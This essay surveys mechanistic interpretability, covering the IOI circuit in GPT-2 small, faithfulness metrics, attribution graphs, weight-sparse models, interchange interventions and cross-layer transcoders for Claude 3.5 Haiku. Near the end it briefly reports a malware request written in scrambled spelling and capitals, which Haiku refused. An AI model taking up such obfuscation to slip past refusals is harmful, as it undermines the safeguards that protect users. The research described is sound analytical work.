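The 87% compares the circuit's average score with the model's average score. A circuit that scored 6 on a sentence where the model scored 1, and 1 on a sentence where the model scored 6, would therefore look perfectly faithful on this measure.

### Sentences outside the templates

If GPT-2 small chooses a name by ruling out repeated ones, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%. Their account predicted this weakness, although they admit that someone could have found these sentences without it.

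But the model still got more than three quarters of the confusing sentences right, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how, since removing every repeated name leaves none. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on sentences of this type:

| How often "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
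|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit on its own, replacing every path outside it with averages. The only path they keep into the heads that detect repetition starts at the second "John", so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" repeats too and always suppresses "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

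Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits reused every head of the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the list of heads. The three-step description generalises less well, because it predicts failure where the model mostly succeeds.

### The model's own mistakes

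Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small also preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 new, ordinary IOI sentences. A full account of the behaviour should reproduce these errors too. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automatic methods, replacing the rest of the model with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. These figures depend on the replacement values, as all circuit scores do. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagrees with a wrong answer gives the right one. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, but it agreed with the model on almost 99% of all sentences because errors are so rare.

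Zhang and colleagues next looked for what was missing by adding heads at particular word positions, 63 in all, and testing the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the correct answers dropped by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors.

Some of the missing computation depends on the object being given, which the three-step algorithm leaves out. One test replaced the information that the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", so that "gave a bone to" effectively became "gave a snack to". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

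Circuits for other tasks gave mixed results. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2, a Google model, kept 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gaps between the two rates on such questions shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared only questions on which the model was about equally confident. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, one automatic method found a circuit that reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

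### One head, two routes

A head can belong to the circuit on every prompt and still receive different instructions from one prompt to the next. To check for this, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI sentence that a model completed correctly. For each attention head they split the vectors it reads into contributions from earlier components, ranked these with integrated gradients, and removed them one by one until the head no longer attended to the word in question. The contributions they had to remove became connections in the circuit, which they then traced back further. They measured how far apart two circuits $A$ and $B$ are by the share of connections that only one of them has:

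$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether the opening clause named the indirect object before or after the subject. The sentence's wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, wording mattered more than name order.

One of Wang and colleagues' name movers copies the answer in both of GPT-2 small's prompt groups, but the signals that direct it in the two groups have a negative cosine similarity. Franco and colleagues used a language model to label the signals and treat the labels as only suggestive. According to the labels, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item of a pair when it comes second, and the name mover relies on looser cues about repeated structure when it comes first.

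A similar pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. The model used largely the same components in each language, but the signals between those components were partly language-specific. More closely related languages had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.88, though over only six language pairs).

An average over all the English prompts would correctly show this head to be a name mover, but would hide that GPT-2 small has two ways of making it attend to the right name.

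### Why attribution graphs belong to one prompt

Diagrams like the one in which Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin are called *attribution graphs*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and they build each graph for one fixed prompt. They run the model on that prompt and freeze its attention patterns (which words each head attends to and how strongly) and the scale factors that normalise its activations. They then add back the replacement model's error on that prompt, so the result matches the original model's output there exactly. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which holds only near one point.

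The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$, with the frozen parts held still. This is gradient times input again, applied between two features inside the network. Both factors change with the prompt, because other prompts activate other features and produce other attention patterns. So an attribution graph belongs in the same cell of the table as a gradient map, even though its authors go on to check it with interventions. It also doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, since the method takes the attention patterns as given.

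### Weights that mean nothing

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the model without relying on a particular prompt. The weights between the replacement model's features are the same for every input, so reading them would give the kind of global description that Olah hoped for. They found these *global weights* often harder to interpret than single-prompt graphs, which they attribute to *interference*, but they did use them to explain how a model adds small numbers.

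Interference arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose three features share a plane, with directions spaced 120° apart. A later component that detects feature 2 measures how far the activation points along feature 2's direction. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, that component gets

$$\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac12 .$$

A ReLU then turns the $-\tfrac12$ into zero, so the connection has no effect. But anyone reading the weights sees a connection of $-\tfrac12$ from feature 1 to feature 2 and may mistake it for part of a mechanism.

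A later paper from the same group, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such links in a transformer with a single layer. It rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct weights between words, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model has to complete the chemical name ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the fragment "IN". The largest weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the network outweigh it, so it does almost no damage.

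The size of a weight therefore told them little about whether it mattered. They scored each weight by estimating, over about 537 million tokens of text, how much removing it would change the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even so, they estimate that the helpful weights outnumber the parameters of the original network.

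This weakens Olah's argument that someone who reads the weights doesn't need to sample the inputs. Separating mechanism from noise in a one-layer model required averaging over half a billion tokens, and the result holds for text like that. A weight that is noise on the training data could still change the output on an unusual prompt.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. Ablating the few components in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, even though the rest of the network was left intact.

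A small circuit still describes what a weight does on one set of prompts, and the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore tests single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the weight-sparse models had their own explanation, unlike in dense models. Since a weight is the same number on every input, this is some of the most direct evidence that a global explanation is possible.

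Weight-sparse models keep only "some language modeling capability", according to the 2026 paper. The 16-fold figure compares networks with equal loss, so it leaves out any extra size the sparse ones needed to reach that loss. To explain an existing dense model, researchers can train a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two at each layer, but the explanation then depends on those maps.

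In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the activations sparse instead of the weights. In each layer of their five-layer model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at each step. They had a language model describe a sample of neurons and then use the descriptions to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% of the time for those of a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model needed layers eight times as wide, and it was trained only on short children's stories.

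The circuits that Korznikov and colleagues found are local. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". They repeated the search on 15 more prompts and found a separate circuit for each, with a median of 12 neurons. A person can read each circuit, but that doesn't show what the circuits have in common.

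### Algorithms that outlast their components

Training a network again from different random weights gives different heads and neurons, so an explanation in terms of particular components may describe an accident of one training run. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what stays the same. At a chosen layer, the method collects the activations $h_i$ on many inputs, measured from their average, and the gradients $g_j$ of the output with respect to those activations. It then forms the products

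$$M_{ij} = h_i \cdot g_j .$$

The entries with $i = j$ are gradient times input for each example, so the matrix is a global summary of many saliency calculations. Its main directions define a small subspace, which Schiffman calls a *core*. Schiffman then intervenes by keeping only the core or removing it.

In three small networks that learned the same random process, the weights were almost unrelated and the cores were nearly at right angles. Yet each core had three dimensions and carried the same information, with a correlation of about 0.99 after alignment. In networks trained on modular addition, the method found the familiar rotations without anyone guessing the algorithm first.

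Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In all of them, whether the model chose "is" or "are" depended on a single direction in one of the late layers. Schiffman measured how often a model leans more towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was at least 0.91 with only that direction left in place, at most 0.25 with it removed, and at most 0.10 with it reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

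For IOI, removing a core at the final word alone left the behaviour largely intact, as one would expect from a task with several steps, so Schiffman extracted a second core at the repeated name. Together the two had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. On new names and unseen sentence patterns, keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing both reduced it to between 0.53 and 0.69. Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the core at the final word from the core at the repeated name. Applied to a different model, this map predicted 60% of the change at the final word on average, compared with 77% for that model's own map.

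This is the broadest evidence for a global account in language models, but a core describes less than a circuit does. It shows where the answer is represented at two points in the computation but not how earlier heads produced it, so it is compatible with the two routes that Franco and colleagues found. Researchers also have to define a precise question for each task before they can extract a core, and Schiffman concedes that necessity, sufficiency and control are "an incomplete vocabulary" for describing a mechanism.

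### How far the global claims reach

Nanda and colleagues' account of the adding network is global in that it covers all of that network's inputs, but it doesn't cover all networks that add. Schiffman's result on verbs carries over to free text, where reversing the direction caused grammatical errors in all six models, even with verbs that hadn't been used to find that direction. This supports a global claim about one variable, the subject's grammatical number.

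For indirect object identification (IOI), researchers can claim that certain heads, and certain small parts of the activations, carry the answer on average when one name repeats. This doesn't justify the broader claim that GPT-2 small simply removes repeated names, because the model usually succeeds when both names repeat, and some of its errors on ordinary sentences depend on the object.

Attribution graphs, patches on one pair of prompts, and the circuits that Korznikov and colleagues extracted are as local as a saliency heat map. Unlike a heat map, they also describe intermediate steps that a researcher can look for on other prompts. The researcher has to check whether those steps recur, because in GPT-2 small, swapping the order of two names was enough to change the circuit.

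## Whether a successful intervention verifies a mechanism

A circuit can fail on prompts that nobody tried. Even on the prompts a researcher has tested, she has to show that the network works as she describes. She can use several kinds of intervention for this, and they differ greatly in how much a success proves.

### Four tests on a network of two neurons

The XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This small network computes it:

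$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = n_1 - 2n_2 .$$

Its answer is 1 if $y$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The neuron $n_2$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher can't see this from the weights and has to find it out by intervening.

Ablation is the weakest test. If she sets $n_2$ to zero, the input (1,1) gives $y = 2$ and the network wrongly answers 1. This shows that the network depends on $n_2$, but not what $n_2$ does.

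A stronger test is to run a circuit alone and see whether it reproduces the behaviour. This network needs both hidden neurons, so its only working circuit is the whole hidden layer. The test shows where the computation happens but not what each neuron contributes.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a claim about what information a component carries. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input for which that information is the same. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change. Suppose she claims that $n_2$ only records whether $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. That condition is false for both (1,1) and (0,0), so if she is right, the two inputs are interchangeable for $n_2$. But running the network on (1,1) with the value of $n_2$ from (0,0) changes the answer from 0 to 1, which refutes the claim. The test can fail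 to catch a claim that attributes too much information to a component. If she had claimed that $n_2$ records the exact input, no two inputs would have been interchangeable, and the claim would have passed automatically.

The strictest test requires a complete algorithm. Here are two that compute XOR:

- Algorithm A computes $v = (a \text{ AND } b)$, then returns 1 if at least one input is 1 and $v$ is 0.
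- Algorithm B computes $p = (a \text{ AND NOT } b)$, then returns 1 if $p$ is 1, or if $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.

In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher patches an activation from one input, the *source*, into a run on another, the *base*, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Take (1,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source. After the swap, Algorithm A has $v = 0$ and at least one input equal to 1, so it predicts 1. Algorithm B predicts 0, because $p$ is 0 on both inputs and the swap changes nothing. In the network, $n_1$ stays at 2 and $n_2$ becomes 0, so $y = 2$ and the answer is 1. This result is consistent with the claim that $n_2$ holds $v$ and refutes the claim that it holds $p$.

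*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a network $N$ with a unit $V$, and an algorithm $A$ with a variable $v$, over a set of inputs $X$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{x'\in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{V\leftarrow V(x')}(x) = A_{v\leftarrow v(x')}(x)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source, and the bracket counts 1 when the outputs match. With large input sets, researchers sample pairs instead of trying them all. XOR has only 16 pairs:

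| Base input | A predicts, for sources (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | B predicts | Network with $n_2$ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Algorithm A scores 100% and algorithm B scores 62.5%. But a neuron with no connection to the output would score 11 out of 16, or 69%, for either algorithm, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. An IIA of 70% can therefore be strong evidence for a mechanism or almost none, depending on the task.

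Interchange interventions come from *causal abstraction*, a theory that defines when a simple algorithm correctly summarizes a complicated system. Geiger and colleagues present it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. They want the field to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

### What ablation gets wrong

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

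A network with two more neurons, $n_3 = \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $n_4 = \text{ReLU}(b-a)$, shows how this can happen. It also computes XOR:

$$y = 0.4\,n_1 - 0.8\,n_2 + 0.6\,n_3 + 0.6\,n_4 .$$

Suppose a researcher proposes $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the circuit. If she sets the other two neurons to zero, $y$ never rises above 0.4, so the circuit always answers 0 and gets half the inputs wrong. If she instead sets each of them to its average of 0.25, together they add a constant 0.3. Then $y$ is 0.7 when the answer should be 1 and 0.3 when it should be 0, so the circuit gets every input right. The averages carry no information about the current input, but they bring $y$ close enough to the threshold for the signal from $n_1$ and $n_2$ to decide the answer.

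Ablation can also make an important component look useless. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on *self-repair* in language models, where normally inactive backup components start working when an earlier component is ablated. Suppose a component $c$ copies the input $x$, a backup computes $r = \text{ReLU}(x - c)$, and the output is $c + r$. With $x = 1$, $c$ supplies the whole output and $r$ is 0. Setting $c$ to zero raises $r$ to 1, so the output stays at 1. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave much like $r$.

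If a researcher knows where the backup is, she can ablate $c$ while holding $r$ at its usual value of 0, and the output then drops to 0.

### Rival algorithms that both pass

A different problem with the strictest test is that two algorithms can both pass it. In the four-neuron network, algorithm A scores 100% when the researcher matches $v$ to $n_2$, and algorithm B scores 100% when she matches $p$ to $n_3$. For example, with base (1,1) and source (0,0), swapping $n_2$ gives $y = 0.8$, and A predicts 1. With base (1,0) and source (0,0), swapping $n_3$ gives $y = 0.4$, and B predicts 0. The other pairs also match the predictions. A researcher who thought of only one algorithm would find perfect agreement and might report that algorithm as *the* mechanism.

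In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this situation in trained networks. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these, they looked for consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

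They also started from two candidate algorithms, which compute XOR in the same way as A and B, and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. They counted only fairly small circuits, so the true numbers are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

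In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They also report finding several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, but they give no counts.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of them use the same threshold for a neuron whose inputs are a "not both" signal and a "neither" signal, but in one the neuron is an OR gate and in the other it copies the "not both" signal. These gates differ only if "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which can't happen. Other disagreements are more substantial. One neuron in the same list counts as "not both" with a threshold of $-0.003$ and as "neither" with a threshold of 0.321, and the test gives no reason to prefer either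 threshold.

For that same network they also tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and only four matched its neurons, in twelve different ways altogether. In all twelve matches, the same neuron holds $a$ AND $b$ or its negation, but the matches differ on some of the other neurons. The 159 matches in the first network are more troubling, because they include algorithms with different intermediate steps.

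The four-neuron network suggests that we can test such rivals by intervening on the neurons each one leaves out. If algorithm A were the whole explanation, setting $n_3$ and $n_4$ to zero would change nothing, but the network then outputs 0 on every input. If B were the whole explanation, swapping $n_2$ would change nothing, but inserting its value from (1,1) into a run on (1,0) changes the output from 1 to 0. Neither algorithm is therefore a complete account, though each is right about one neuron. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend returning to the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states. IIA as researchers now use it checks only the parts that the explanation mentions.

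### A patch that creates its own pathway

Features usually correspond to directions in activation space rather than single neurons, so researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction that makes such a patch work. Makelov and colleagues show that the search can find one even in a place the model doesn't use.

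Their example is a network that copies a number. From the input $x$ it computes three activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, which they call *disconnected*. They call $h_2$ *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it. The information travels through $h_3$. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

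$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0), \qquad (1,0,1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt2}\,v = (3,2,1), \qquad 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5 .$$

The output is now 5, as if the researcher had replaced the input. The disconnected activation supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant activation carried it to the output, although neither takes part in the normal computation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Each MLP layer in this model has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. At least three quarters of the layer's activation space is therefore disconnected. They trained one direction in the eighth MLP layer and another in the residual stream after that layer, both meant to carry the order of the two names. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference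 for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
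| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction got most of its effect from activity that the model can't use, whereas the residual direction kept almost all its effect without such activity. Makelov and colleagues tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction's effect wasn't limited to its training examples. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. This is their best argument, because if a working direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one is no evidence that the layer takes part in the task. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch, and checking how other components write to and read from the direction.

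### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see the effect as a fact about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods should find. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' check would reject a direction that everyone accepts. The activation $h_3$ carries the copied number, but the part of it that affects the output through the output weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along this part gives 1.8, so most of the effect disappears.

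That result depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, makes the patch add 1.6 to $h_2$ and 0.8 to $h_3$, and the output is $2(1.6) + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but here it removes the loss. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because its readable part points the same way, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP direction lost most of its effect and the residual direction didn't.

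Their other objections are stronger. They point out that flipping only 4% of answers is hardly a finding when GPT-2 solves the task on 91.6% of examples. The measure of preference can also mislead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, it has removed about half the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of half the preference matters, because several such components together would flip the answer.

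They also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A direction trained on one pair can hardly show how the model stores facts in general, and the algorithm the experiment tests amounts to "return the other answer".

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. So both groups agree on where the information is. They also agree that whether a direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of units, since Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's activations makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They disagree about whether a successful patch shows what the network does or only what someone can make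 it do. Knowing what a network can be made to do may be enough for someone who wants to control it, but a claim about its mechanism has to describe what it does without the intervention.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses linear maps between activations and the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear, and some features may not be represented linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task.

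The result assumes that there are countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. If some activation leads to each output, the map can translate the result of a swap into an activation that produces the desired output. The match is then perfect, but it comes from the map's own computation.

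Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the match to the natural algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With maps that were themselves neural networks, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even in a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which only stores the first vector, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

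They repeated the experiment on indirect object identification with the Pythia language models, which have between 31 and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched every model perfectly before training. Because untrained models pass it perfectly, this test has the same defect that Adebayo and colleagues found in Guided Backpropagation.

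The maps did fail one test, in which Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. The IIA was low because the maps had learned to handle particular names rather than the order of names in general.

### The proposed repairs

The most direct repair is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after full training, and their score rose roughly as the model's ability did. With this limit, the test can again reject an untrained network. But it assumes that the feature is linear, which the test then can't confirm. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear result but admit that they can't justify this formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Testing on new names also helps, though Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction passed such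 a test.

Statistical tests address the possibility that an intervention succeeded by chance. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues test whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Of the six circuits they tested from earlier research, those built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Such tests give researchers an agreed standard for calling a circuit good, but two different circuits can both meet it.

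Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, concentrate on the intermediate steps. IIA compares outputs, so it never directly checks whether the network's internal states match the algorithm's. They require a researcher to provide two translations for each step, one from activations to the algorithm's terms and one back. In the two-neuron network, the first could read "$n_2$ is above 0.5" as "both inputs are 1". An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms, each with at most a small error rate $\varepsilon$:

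| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| The translated activations match the algorithm's states | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the algorithm's steps into the network leaves its output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column is necessary because errors can add up. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study of the adding network, by Nanda and colleagues, provided the evidence in the left-hand column but not the right. To check an axiom, a researcher counts failures on a sample of inputs and calculates a confidence interval for the error rate.

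They report that all four axioms hold for the explanation of the adding network and for their own explanation of a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables have a solution. In their explanation, the transformer first identifies the clauses and then tries the possible values of the variables.

The axioms restore a check on the steps, but they don't guarantee a single explanation. The researcher chooses the translations, and one complicated enough to identify every input could satisfy all four axioms for any correct algorithm. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms therefore need a limit on the translations, just as IIA needs a limit on the maps.

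### A refutable claim against a heat map

As with the adding network, a saliency map for XOR would give only two scores, one for $a$ and one for $b$, and couldn't rule out algorithm A or algorithm B. An interchange intervention can, and in the two-neuron network a single swap showed that $n_2$ doesn't hold $p$. The test eliminated 52 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried. Even when several explanations survive, a researcher can see what they share and look for an experiment that would distinguish them.

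This advantage depends on how the researcher runs the test. Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to try, so researchers usually propose a few by hand. If a researcher tests only one algorithm and it fits, then in a large network many others may fit as well. If she also uses a map flexible enough to fit an untrained network, the test could not have failed, and her diagram deserves no more trust than a heat map that looks the same for random weights.

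A narrower claim is easier to defend. In the four-neuron network, the claim that $n_2$ tracks whether both inputs are 1 and that the answer depends on it passes every test above, whatever else the network does. But ablating $n_3$ and $n_4$ refutes the claim that the network computes XOR by algorithm A. If a study limits its alignment maps, compares against untrained networks and tests at least one serious rival hypothesis, a successful intervention supports the first kind of claim better than any saliency map could. Verifying the second kind also requires showing that the rest of the network plays no part.

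## Replacement models and labelled features

A researcher can list the XOR network's neurons and write down rival algorithms by hand. Nobody can do that for a commercial language model, so in 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a replacement model and traced its computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One example is the diagram that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Getting from Haiku to that diagram and back took several steps, and the researchers checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

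### Training the replacement

In a transformer, attention heads move information between words, and MLP layers process it at each word. The replacement imitates only the MLP layers. It is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large set of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the MLP's output there, the transcoder computes

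$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The entries of $a^\ell$ are the feature activations, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat y^\ell$ towards $y^\ell$ and penalises active features, so only a few are active at each word.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per word, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the error was about 11.5% with 10 million features, 88 of them active per word.

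Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with all its MLP layers replaced at once, so errors in early layers carried over into later ones. This replacement model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the figure. These numbers measure how closely the replacement imitates the model's activations and outputs, not whether it computes them in the same way.

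### Adding what the replacement misses

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the replacement's error at each layer and word as an *error node*. The corrected replacement matches Haiku's output on that prompt, but only because the correction guarantees it.

Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure the *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that traces back to words in the prompt. If features accounted for 90% of the influence at each of five successive steps and errors for the rest, the score would be $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A second measure, *completeness*, gives partial credit for paths that end at an error. For one line of patent text, the 18-layer model's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With transcoders that write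 only to their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

On some prompts, most of the nodes are error nodes. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Drawing the graph for one prompt

The weights of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input when the attention patterns are held fixed. In the Dallas graph, features for "Texas" combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

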